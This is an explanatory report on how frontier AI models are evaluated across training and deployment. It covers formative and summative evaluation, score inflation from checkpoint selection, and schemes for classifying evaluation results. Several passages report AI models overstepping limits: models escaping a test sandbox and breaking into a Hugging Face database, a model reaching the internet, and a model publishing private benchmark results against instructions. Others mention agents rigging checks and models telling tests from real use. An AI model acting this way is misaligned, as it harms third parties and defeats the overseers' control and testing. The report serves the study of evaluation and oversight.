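# What evaluations of frontier AI models should find out before, during and after deployment

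## The life of a frontier model and the decisions that evaluations inform

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few companies can afford. Those companies test their models from training onwards and use the results to decide whether to continue training, who may use a model, and what protections it needs before they do.

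### From training to withdrawal

Pre-training comes first. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a large network of simple computing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them, called "weights", whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has taken in a great deal of information but needs more work before it is a usable assistant.

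That work is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of medical images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on either people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Each copy saved along the way is called a checkpoint, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently.

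Before people can use a model, the developer combines it with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Some systems also include "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan, use tools and carry out a task over many steps. A model set up this way is called an AI agent.

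The first people to use a new system usually work for the company that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (August 2026) described an unreleased Anthropic model, known only as "Model 2", that staff already used heavily to write software and automate engineering. Staff may also use a different version from the one customers later get. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell to what extent internal safeguards are generally weaker, and the Apollo primer calls its account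 of the differences speculative.

In a limited release, only selected outsiders can use the system. Google chose a limited release for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, withholding the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The US government was to get access first, and Google planned to collect testers' feedback before opening the model more widely (the Slovenian outlet 24ur, *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*).

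After general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the system, and other companies can build their own products on it. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, so a fault too rare to appear in a few thousand tests will show up in use. Developers also keep changing the system by fine-tuning it again, connecting it to newer data or giving it new tools, without repeating pre-training.

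A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it by cutting off access. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily. A developer may also withdraw a model before release. In July 2026 OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model that had, among other things, published its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub despite instructions to keep them private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

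### What an evaluation tests

An evaluation is a planned test or study that yields evidence about what a model or system can do, tends to do, or causes. AI developers use the word this way, but it has a different meaning in risk management standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in those standards, gathering information about a risk is "risk analysis", and "risk evaluation" is the later step of deciding whether the risk is acceptable. People still have to make that decision after they have the test scores.

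Every evaluation tests one version of a model with particular instructions, tools, surrounding software and safeguards. A result obtained without tools may not hold once the model is given a web browser.

Three kinds of evaluation recur throughout the field. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it is made to try, such as whether it can break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as how often an agent rigs the check on a programming task it cannot solve honestly. A safeguard evaluation tests how well protective measures hold once they are in place. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an example from 2026, in which the company built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons and compared the system's findings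 with those of outside participants who had attacked the same filters for rewards.

Results about a model's capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards cannot substitute for one another. A model that can break into computers may show no tendency to do so unprompted, and its filters may or may not stop a criminal who asks for help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore has separate parts for capability levels, the robustness of safeguards and alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

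Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, further training on the kind of task being tested, added tools, and ways around the safeguards. Testers who do too little elicitation will underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. They can also overestimate it if they tune their methods on the tasks they use for scoring. The institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out a model's full abilities.

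A threshold links an evaluation result to an action by setting in advance the level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. This wording may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Google has added "tracked" tiers below some of its existing red lines, which give it an earlier point at which to act.

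The AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too young for independent tests to assure anyone that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that test results from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, partly because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. This is a strong reason to keep gathering evidence after a model has passed its tests.

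### Before, during and after deployment

Frontier models are deployed in stages rather than on a single day. GPT-4 was in practical use for half a year before its public launch, and Argon was at first released only to chosen users. Yet many sources treat deployment as a single event. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) refers to "training, deployment, and post-deployment monitoring", and writers commonly call everything after the first release "post-deployment". That label covers both a trial with a few dozen trusted organisations and a service with hundreds of millions of users. Similarly, a "pre-deployment" test may concern a model that staff have relied on for months.

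OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) instead distinguishes three stages: research, in which models stay inside sealed-off test environments ("sandboxes"); internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. This separates testing from staff use but groups limited and general release together. Published classifications of evaluation information use other divisions.

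The three periods in the rest of this report are based on how access to a model widens. "Deployment" means any use of a model beyond testing, starting with use by the developer's own staff.

- Before deployment: from the start of training up to first use.
- During deployment: while access widens from staff to selected outsiders.
- After deployment: from general release until withdrawal.

"After deployment" here means after the roll-out is complete. The phrase is awkward, because the model is still deployed then, but it is too well established to replace.

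The borders between these periods are not sharp in practice. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that AI agents blur the stages in existing technical standards, since agents act in many real settings with little supervision and tests done beforehand predict their behaviour poorly. Testing can also do harm in any period. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. Transformer reported that one was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The test affected an outside company even though it was not deployment by the definition above.

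### The decisions that need information

Five decisions come up in the life of nearly every frontier model.

| Decision | When it comes up | Who takes it | Who else relies on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training, or pause | Before deployment | The developer's research and safety leadership | Security staff; outside organisations that a model in training could affect |
| Allow internal use | At the end of the first period | The developer, after an internal review | Employees who will use the model; the board |
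| Widen access | During deployment | The developer's leadership | Governments, outside testers, companies that plan to build on the model |
| Add or strengthen safeguards | In any period | The developer; also companies that run the model in their own products | Users, regulators, likely targets of misuse |
| Change or withdraw the model | Mostly after deployment | The developer, if it controls access; otherwise each holder of a copy | Customers, regulators, people harmed by a fault |

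The decision to continue training long depended mostly on cost and progress, but in August 2026 it publicly became a safety decision. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

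OpenAI and Anthropic both now describe a formal review that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its review process. OpenAI also says that it holds models back from wider access, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Developers often have to decide on safeguards before they have a firm result. OpenAI's criteria for Critical cybersecurity capability include finding unknown flaws in secure systems without human guidance. In August 2026, its Astra model did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out this level, though it had not classified the model as Critical. Despite the inconclusive result, OpenAI restricted its own researchers by pausing all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according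 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In all these cases the developer decides about its own model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So the people responsible for the company's commercial success also decide whether the evidence is good enough, subject to that oversight. This is the main reason it matters who else can see the evidence. Governments use test results to prepare for new risks, and regulators increasingly expect them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's assessments to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But legal duties apply mainly when a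 system goes to outside users, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Outsiders mostly know only what the developer chooses to tell them about the first two decisions in the table.

Developers have made some of these choices in advance. METR, which itself tests frontier models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A timetable leaves open what the evaluations should find out, and there is always more to test than time allows. The AI Security Institute says a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and the most thorough testing takes several weeks.

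Evaluators should first name the decision they need to inform, then the information that could change it. This holds whether they want to improve the model (formative evaluation) or judge it (summative evaluation).

Suppose a developer must decide whether employees may use a newly trained model as a coding agent with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its code. The decision could depend on how often the agent, given those same tools in a sealed test, goes beyond what its user permitted, and on how many such violations the monitoring software catches when testers plant them. Before testing, the developer writes down that employees will get the agent without internet access if the monitor misses more than a stated share of the planted violations. A high score on a graduate chemistry exam would not affect this decision, but it could matter a good deal some months later,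 when the developer is deciding whether to offer the model to the public and worries about strangers seeking help with a weapon.

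## Evaluating to improve a model and evaluating to judge it

A developer that tests a coding agent can use the result formatively, to improve the agent, for instance by training it further on the kind of task it failed. It can also use the result summatively, to decide whether employees may use the agent. Both terms come from education research, where scholars have argued over them for almost sixty years, and much of that argument applies to AI.

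### Scriven's distinction

The philosopher Michael Scriven coined the terms "formative" and "summative" evaluation in 1967, during a dispute about how to evaluate school curricula. *Evaluation In Instructional Design* (Johnson and Dick, 2012) reports that millions of dollars had gone into new textbooks and teaching methods, but evaluators compared them with the old ones only after they were published, and many of the students who used them turned out to have learned very little. The psychologist Lee Cronbach had argued in 1963 that evaluation helps education more while a course can still be changed than once it is on the market.

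Scriven (1972) thought this went too far. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German version of his 1967 essay, separates the goal of evaluation from its roles. The goal is to establish how well something works, whether it works better than the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost, and this is much the same for a coffee machine, a house plan or a curriculum. The role depends on who needs the answer. In the formative role, results stay with the people developing the curriculum, who use them to improve it. In the summative role, results go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement to pay for. Scriven's counterexample to Cronbach was a set of successful but racist primary-school books from the late 1950s, which schools dropped only after a negative summative evaluation.

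Ithaca College's *Formative evaluation* says that whom an evaluation is for matters more than when it is done, although people often remember formative evaluation as early and summative evaluation as late. It repeats the evaluator Robert Stake's analogy, in which the cook's tasting of the soup is formative and the guests' tasting is summative. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) gives an example of one tasting that is both, since a Michelin inspector's opinion is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef. The paper also relays Scriven's remark that a formative evaluation can become summative by default, when a budget decision is due and nothing else is available. The same would happen if an AI developer reached its launch date with only the scores its training team used for debugging.

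The method also doesn't determine whether an evaluation is formative or summative, because either kind can look at how something works or at its results. Clinton and Hattie report examples from Scriven. In a formative evaluation, a shooting instructor can help a pupil improve by reporting only where each shot landed. An inspector doing a summative evaluation can recommend closing a nursing home purely because of how the staff treat patients and handle money.

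Some AI research nevertheless distinguishes formative from summative evaluation by timing. Nguyen (2024) describes formative evaluation as guiding improvements during development and summative evaluation as assessing results afterwards. Nguyen classes *Ollabench*, a test of how well language models reason about employees' compliance with security rules, as formative because its intended users are at an early stage of building an application and need to choose a model. This is right for the application, but choosing or rejecting any of the 21 models Nguyen compared is a judgement of that model, and nobody needs to change it as a result.

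Timing is a poor guide to whether an evaluation of a frontier model is meant to improve the model or to judge it, though Clinton and Hattie sometimes use it ("during or after"). A developer may judge a checkpoint halfway through training to decide whether to continue the run, and may collect complaints about a released model solely to fix its faults.

Scriven held that formative evaluation needs the same rigour as summative evaluation, because a careless result partway through sends the project in the wrong direction. If a safety test wrongly marks cautious answers as failures, the training team will spend weeks making the model less cautious, and a sound test before release will reveal the damage but not undo it. Scriven also wanted formative evaluation to give some early indication of the final verdict.

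### Things that never reach a final form

Scriven's scheme fits a textbook, which is eventually finished and printed, better than it fits something that people never stop revising. Patton (2010), in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned*, describes facing this problem when he evaluated a leadership programme for small towns in Minnesota. His five-year contract provided for two and a half years of formative evaluation, then two and a half of summative evaluation. The programme's staff happily used the first findings to change their recruitment, activities and teaching, but they refused when Patton told them to stop making changes so that he could attribute any results to a fixed programme. New groups of participants had different needs, immigrants were moving into the region, and the internet was changing local work. The director told Patton that he never wanted the summative evaluation.

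Patton improvised an alternative that he called developmental evaluation. He and two colleagues joined the programme's design team and supplied it with data as it tried new approaches, using a different evaluation design each year for more than six years. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report. Patton distinguishes this from formative evaluation, which he sees as preparing a programme for a summative test. In his account, a developmental evaluator does not expect the programme to reach a settled version. The foundation that paid for the programme still had to decide periodically whether to continue, and its board used the evaluators' record of the changes and their results.

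Daniel Stufflebeam organised evaluation around the decisions it informs. He developed his CIPP model in the 1960s for the social programmes of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The letters stand for context, input, process and product, or roughly the need, the plan, the execution and the outcome. Each part informs a different decision, and evaluators can use it to guide future improvements to a programme or to judge the programme in retrospect. The last column applies the scheme to a coding agent.

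| Part | To improve | To judge | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What needs doing? | Did the programme address important needs? | Which tasks do engineers want to hand over, and what could go wrong? |
| Input | How should we do it? | Was the plan defensible? | Would a planned monitoring system cover the agent's access to company code? |
| Process | Are we doing it? | Did we carry out the plan well? | Did the monitor run on every session, and did anyone read its alerts? |
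| Product | Is it succeeding? | Did it succeed? | How much useful work did the agent do, and how often did it exceed its permissions? |

Most published AI evaluations belong in the last row because they test what the model does. The process row is easy to neglect. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of planted violations in a test provides no protection if staff have switched it off, and no test of the model would reveal this.

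### Development and assurance evaluations at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes a distinction similar to Scriven's. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety testing of the company's Gemini models, particularly Gemini Ultra. The teams began with two overlapping but distinct goals, improving models and improving decisions, and used a separate kind of evaluation for each.

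Development evaluations show the people building a model how its checkpoints perform on a given part of the safety policy, such as hate speech or child safety. Developers may run them regularly to follow progress, compare the model with similar ones and decide what to fix next. Teams attached to the release process conduct assurance evaluations, which inform the decision about public release. These evaluations cover the most critical safety categories and use prompts that the development team cannot see, which Weidinger and colleagues call "arm's-length" testing.

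Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the prompts. The first is data contamination. If test questions end up in the training data, the model may have learned the answers rather than the ability being tested. The second is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A team that sees its model fail forty prompts about self-harm can train it on those forty and pass the test, with little change in how the model responds to other prompts about self-harm.

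Google DeepMind also took steps that help more with judging a model than with improving it. Before the first Gemini release, a council of senior staff who review the company's work for ethics and safety met to learn what the assurance evaluations measured and how to interpret the coming results. Learning this beforehand makes it harder for reviewers to explain away a bad result. Human testers also attacked the model in open-ended conversations and adapted to its replies, which is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of prompts. Internal expert teams and independent external partners tested the model as well.

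The assurance tests are "arm's-length" only in that the development team does not see them. The same company builds the model, runs the tests and decides on release. Weidinger and colleagues also do not say how much the developers learn when a model fails an assurance test, although that determines how long the hidden prompts remain useful. Their account dates from 2024 and concerns an early generation of Gemini, so it is good evidence that a large developer can work this way but weak evidence of how Google divides the work for its current models.

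### How choosing the best checkpoint inflates its score

Contamination and training aimed at the test both change the model. Even when nobody has trained on the test, a score can become misleading because someone used it to choose among candidate models.

Suppose a developer gives 20 checkpoints of a model the same 200-question test, and all 20 have a true pass rate of 80%. Their scores will still differ by chance. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is 80 + 1.87 × 2.8, or roughly 85%.

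The developer picks that checkpoint and reports 85%. On a fresh test it will score about 80%, because the extra five points were luck. If the developer had promised to release nothing that scores below 85%, a single checkpoint with a true rate of 80% would have only about a 4% chance of scoring high enough, but the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 60%.

The size of the distortion depends on how many checkpoints compete and how long the test is.

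| Checkpoints compared | Questions | Average best score, if every true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80% |
| 5 | 200 | 83% |
| 20 | 200 | 85% |
| 100 | 200 | 87% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 82% |

In practice, checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the best of 20 will score about 84% on average instead of 85%. But the scores will also share some luck, such as an easy set of questions, and evaluators cannot detect this by comparing the checkpoints with one another.

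Developers compare checkpoints because they also differ in quality. Suppose their true rates are spread around 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The top score will then be about 87%, and the checkpoint that earned it will have a true rate of about 84%. The developer was right to choose that checkpoint and wrong only to quote the 87%. The test served its formative purpose, but using it to select the checkpoint made the score an unreliable measure of that checkpoint.

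Clinton and Hattie want to abolish the phrases "formative test" and "summative test", because any test can serve either purpose and only the interpretation differs. That is true of a test nobody has used yet, but once a team has used a test to pick or train a model, that model's score on it runs too high, however well written the questions are. Whether a test can still judge a model fairly depends on how it has been used with that line of models, so a public benchmark that one developer has tuned against for a year may still be fairly fresh for another.

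The two purposes also call for different designs. A team trying to improve a model wants a quick, cheap test it can run every few days, with many questions where the model is weak and full details of each failure. A reviewer deciding on release wants questions that represent the intended use, enough of them to distinguish a pass from a near miss, and as little of the test disclosed as possible. A developer that uses one test for both purposes has to compromise on each.

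### Rules that follow

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, a set of questions that plays no part in training a model or choosing among versions of it. In the example, the developer would choose a checkpoint on the original 200 questions and then test it once on 200 new ones. The new score will be right on average, but will fall anywhere between about 74% and 86% nineteen times out of twenty. That range is too wide for a decision with a pass mark of 85%, so the developer needs a longer test. Holding questions back also doesn't make them realistic. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using diverse prompts, and modelling some on what customers already ask, as far as privacy rules allow.

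Held-out questions stay held out only if people with an interest in the score cannot access them, which is a reason to have separate teams for training and final evaluation. Scriven wrote that an evaluator who doesn't know a project's aims can contribute little, but one who comes to identify with them easily loses the independence needed to judge the project objectively. He therefore advised using different people for formative and summative evaluation where possible, and letting the formative evaluators help plan the summative one. For AI developers, this suggests that the training team may explain what the model is for and where it is likely to fail, but should not write or see the final questions.

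Even a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the 80% model misses the 85% pass mark, and the team makes a change that has no effect and tries again. If luck varies independently between attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises from about 4% after one attempt to about 20% after five and 36% after ten. Developers should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or write new questions for each one.

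If a held-out test shows that a model gives useful help with a weapon, the people who can fix the model should see the dangerous answers. But once they have the prompts, those prompts become training material. The evaluators can describe the type of failure and keep the prompts private, which preserves the test but makes the repair harder. Or they can hand everything over, retire those prompts and write replacements. For severe harms, handing everything over seems clearly better, because a bad repair would be far worse than having to write new questions. This requires budgeting for replacements from the start.

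Finally, the developer should record which results influenced the model's development. For every test, the record should show how many versions of the model were tested, who saw the scores, who saw individual answers, and what the team changed in response. Someone who reads only "85%" cannot tell whether it came from a single attempt or was the best of 20, and in the example that difference accounts for all of the apparent advantage.

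Keeping evaluation questions secret hampers science because other researchers cannot check them. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation methods published and scrutinised, but warn that making evaluations fully open can spoil them. As a partial solution, they point to technical arrangements that let third parties test the evaluations themselves, such as benchmarks, without giving model developers the questions.

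### What a verdict on a changing model refers to

Scriven gave the example of a book review, which is summative for the first edition but becomes formative if the author uses it to prepare a second. Nearly every evaluation of a frontier model can become formative in the same way. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Google DeepMind learned from monitoring earlier releases that people were likely to ask its models about medicine, employment and current affairs, and then paid particular attention to such questions. If every released model is also used to develop the next, there may be no summative evaluations in this field.

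On Scriven's definition, an evaluation is summative if somebody used it to judge, and it remains summative even if an engineer later uses it for ideas. When OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold in August 2026, it needed an answer about that run, regardless of what it might learn from the same evidence about later ones.

It is harder to say what such a judgement is about when the model has changed by the following month. The usual answer is to tie it to a stated configuration, use and period. A developer might conclude, for instance, that checkpoint 14, with its current instructions, access to the company's code but not to the internet, and the present monitoring software, is acceptable for use by the company's own engineers until the end of June. If someone connects the agent to the internet in May, the verdict is not thereby shown to be wrong. It no longer applies, and someone has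 to decide again. (Which changes should prompt a new evaluation is a subject of its own.)

A verdict in this form makes somebody commit to a claim that later events can contradict. It also prevents the common misuse of citing a test of one version as evidence about another. But the verdict becomes obsolete when the system changes, and a developer that changes its system every fortnight could barely finish a light round of tests before that happened. A verdict can instead cover a range of configurations, such as any set of instructions of a certain kind, provided that evaluators test several from across the range. It then stays valid for longer, but it requires more testing and is less certain.

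Someone who follows Patton would object to holding a programme or service fixed in order to reach a verdict on it. Freezing the Minnesota programme for long enough to judge it properly would have served its participants worse, and freezing an AI service would leave known faults in place for the sake of a clean measurement. On this view, it would be better to watch and judge continuously and correct faults at once. Patton also reports that the foundation's board credited the programme's continuing development in response to events, rather than any fixed version, as what was working. An evaluation of an AI developer could likewise judge how quickly it notices faults, how often its repairs hold, and whether it withdraws changes that go wrong, since these qualities outlast any single configuration.

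Continuous judgement has serious problems as a replacement for verdicts, though. A team that checks a score every day and acts on the first good one repeats the problem in the checkpoint example. Patton's evaluators were members of the design team, and Scriven worried about exactly that closeness. A team can also mistake steady progress for a good enough result. Clinton and Hattie call improvement a weak yardstick, and a filter that goes from stopping 60% of dangerous requests to stopping 80% has improved a great deal but still lets one in five through.

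Weidinger and colleagues discuss a further difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. People understand a technology's effects best after it is in wide use, when they have lost much of their power to shape it. Continuous evaluation keeps adding knowledge after release, but it cannot restore choices that are no longer available. After an open-weight release, what people learn later cannot substitute for a judgement made beforehand.

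The weight a verdict should carry therefore depends largely on whether the developer can undo the step. For a change to a hosted service that the developer can reverse within the hour, close monitoring and a rollback plan may be enough. For a first release to the public or a first connection to the internet, people who are free to refuse should make a dated decision based on held-out tests. An open-weight release needs the strictest such decision. Scriven's original scheme also fits this case best, because the published weights, like a printed textbook, stay as they are. *Adaptation through Developmental Evaluation* allows for a similar transition in social programmes, where a period of continuous adaptation can produce a programme model stable enough for traditional formative and summative evaluation when others want to copy it on a large scale.

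## Classifications of evaluation information and how to choose among them

Suppose testers ask a chat assistant how to make a poison. It gives usable instructions in 2 of 100 conversations that open with the request, and in 30 of 100 where the request follows fifty friendly messages. The testers need to classify this result so that people who can act on it can find it and others can compare it with their own results. Since 2023, researchers, an industry association, a US government agency and the drafters of a European code have proposed at least eight sets of categories for such information.

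The proposals differ mainly because they classify different things. For example, one classifies tests by what they measure, while another classifies facts about usage according to which company holds them. The poison result therefore falls into different categories in different proposals, and in some it has no clear category.

### Sorting tests by method, objective and property

The industry proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024), sorts safety evaluations both by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks (standardised, usually automated tests whose results evaluators can compare across models), red-teaming (testers play the part of an attacker to find flaws) and controlled trials (researchers compare people who have access to an AI model with people who do not). The Forum, an association of AI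 developers, lists these objectives:

- **Maximal capability evaluations** look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before the developer adds safeguards, using every available means, including further training. They show which protections the model needs.
- **Safeguard evaluations** measure how much harmful ability remains once the safeguards are in place, mostly by trying different prompts. They guide decisions about deployment and show whether the model needs more protection.
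- **Uplift studies** estimate how much more people can do with the model than without it. In the Forum's example, one group has a model, another has only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen.

In this scheme, the poison result comes from red-teaming and concerns safeguards. The Forum also divides safeguard evaluations into "domain-agnostic" ones, which look for general weaknesses, and "domain-specific" ones, which concern one kind of misuse. The right repair depends on whether the weakness is general. If long conversations weaken the assistant's refusals on every subject, a better poison filter will not help much. The testers asked only about poisons, so they do not yet know whether it refuses less on other subjects too.

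The Forum's list has no objective for propensities. A developer could add one, since the Forum presents the objectives as examples and its definition of a safety evaluation mentions "behaviors". Otherwise, the scheme has no obvious place for a finding that a coding agent exceeds its permissions during ordinary work.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety, fill this gap. They organise the field along three dimensions:

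- **The property:** capability, propensity or control.
- **The technique:** behavioural techniques examine what a model produces, and internal techniques examine how it works inside, for instance by finding patterns of activity that go with deception.
- **The framework:** the rules that turn a measurement into a decision, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter tests and protections to rising "AI Safety Levels".

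The poison result fits two of these dimensions well, because red-teaming is a behavioural technique and a company could specify in its safety policy what should follow. The property is harder to name. Grey and Segerie define control as whether safety measures hold when the model itself tries to get around them, but here a person was trying to get around them. Propensity comes closest, but they use it for what a model does by default, not after fifty messages of persuasion. Developers who adopt the scheme would benefit from adding safeguards against human misuse as a fourth property.

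Grey and Segerie also point out that any sorting by property can miss risks that come from a combination of properties, such as when a model can both recognise a test and deceive. If one team files the first ability under situational awareness and another files the second under deception, each result may look manageable, and it may be nobody's job to consider them together.

### Describing a single test

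*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks any one test down into seven elements rather than sorting tests into types. It uses terms that evaluators already use and prescribes no order. The last column of the table applies the elements to the poison result.

| Element | What it covers | The poison result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation target | The capability in question and the objective of the test | Whether the assistant can give usable instructions; to inform a release decision |
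| Task | Form of the response, number of steps, single or repeated exchanges | Free-form answers after one message or after fifty |
| Evaluated subject | The exact system, with its settings, tools and means of access | One model version, with its filters on, through the chat interface |
| System inputs | Where the inputs come from, any test dataset, prompting techniques | Friendly messages from testers, then a fixed request |
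| Evaluation instance | What counts as a good or correct response, who judges it, and with what instructions | A chemist judges whether the instructions would work |
| Measurement | The metric and the baseline | Share of conversations with usable instructions, compared with short conversations |
| Result analysis | Qualitative and statistical analysis, future work | At which point refusals gave way, and how certain the rates are |

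The last row would show that, with 100 long conversations, the true failure rate probably lies between about 22% and 40%. The difference from the short conversations is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rate is quite uncertain.

This is the only one of the eight schemes that makes the number of exchanges a separate category. If the testers had used only single messages, a record reading "safeguard evaluation: 2% failure" would have been accurate but very misleading. The "task" row would at least have shown that nobody had tried a long conversation.

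Carro and colleagues use "capability" broadly and exclude studies of what a system causes in real use, which usually involve people as participants. Their framework also doesn't show which tests are missing. A developer could fill in all seven elements for fifty tests of chemistry knowledge and have no test of anything else.

### Sorting by context

Google DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) offers a scheme that does expose missing tests. It sorts evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator examines, and each layer includes more of the context than the one before.

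The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including training data, outputs and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or see its output, including whether it works for them, which groups it works badly for, and whether they rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around the system. For misinformation, an evaluator could measure how often a model makes factual errors, whether people believe them, and whether trust in the news media changes.

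Weidinger and colleagues stress that evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and that forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give early information about systemic impact. The layers therefore do not correspond to the periods before, during and after deployment.

The poison result belongs mainly to the capability layer, because that layer includes adversarial tests and filters. "Capability" here covers much more than what a model can do when it is made to try. The same tests can also provide information about human interaction if the evaluator looks at how much effort the attacker needed. Having to send fifty messages would hinder an attacker in a hurry, but not a patient one using a script. Whether poisonings become more common is a question for the systemic layer, and staged conversations can't answer it.

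Weidinger and colleagues used the layers to look for gaps. They collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer. About three quarters concerned text, only four concerned audio, and none concerned video. Even where there were many evaluations, they were narrow. Of 83 on how AI systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and many of those on discrimination looked only at binary gender or skin colour. These counts are three years old and evaluators have produced many more evaluations since, so the counts are more useful as an example of how to look for gaps than as a guide to where the gaps are now.

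### Sorting the research itself

Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, classified research papers rather than tests. They labelled more than 125 papers on 11 dimensions, grouped under goals, methodologies and cultures. The dimensions include whether a paper reports average or worst-case results, whether its tasks come from real operation or from a designer, and whether the evaluators are researchers, deployers or regulators. They used clusters in the labels to identify six paradigms, which are families of studies with similar aims, methods and assumptions.

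| Paradigm | What evaluators typically do | Usual motivation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Give every system the same tasks and compare average scores | Comparison | 72 |
| Evals | Search for unsafe behaviour, often by attacking the system | Assurance or understanding | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from a pattern of answers | Understanding | 15 |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does | Understanding | 18 |
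| Real-world impact | Run trials with people doing realistic tasks | Comparison | 4 |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Seek guarantees or limits on how badly a system can perform | Assurance | 10 |

A few papers count towards more than one paradigm. Burden and colleagues also looked for variety, so the numbers don't measure how common each approach is in the field. Still, they found only four papers on real-world impact, two years after the Google DeepMind survey found few evaluations outside the capability layer.

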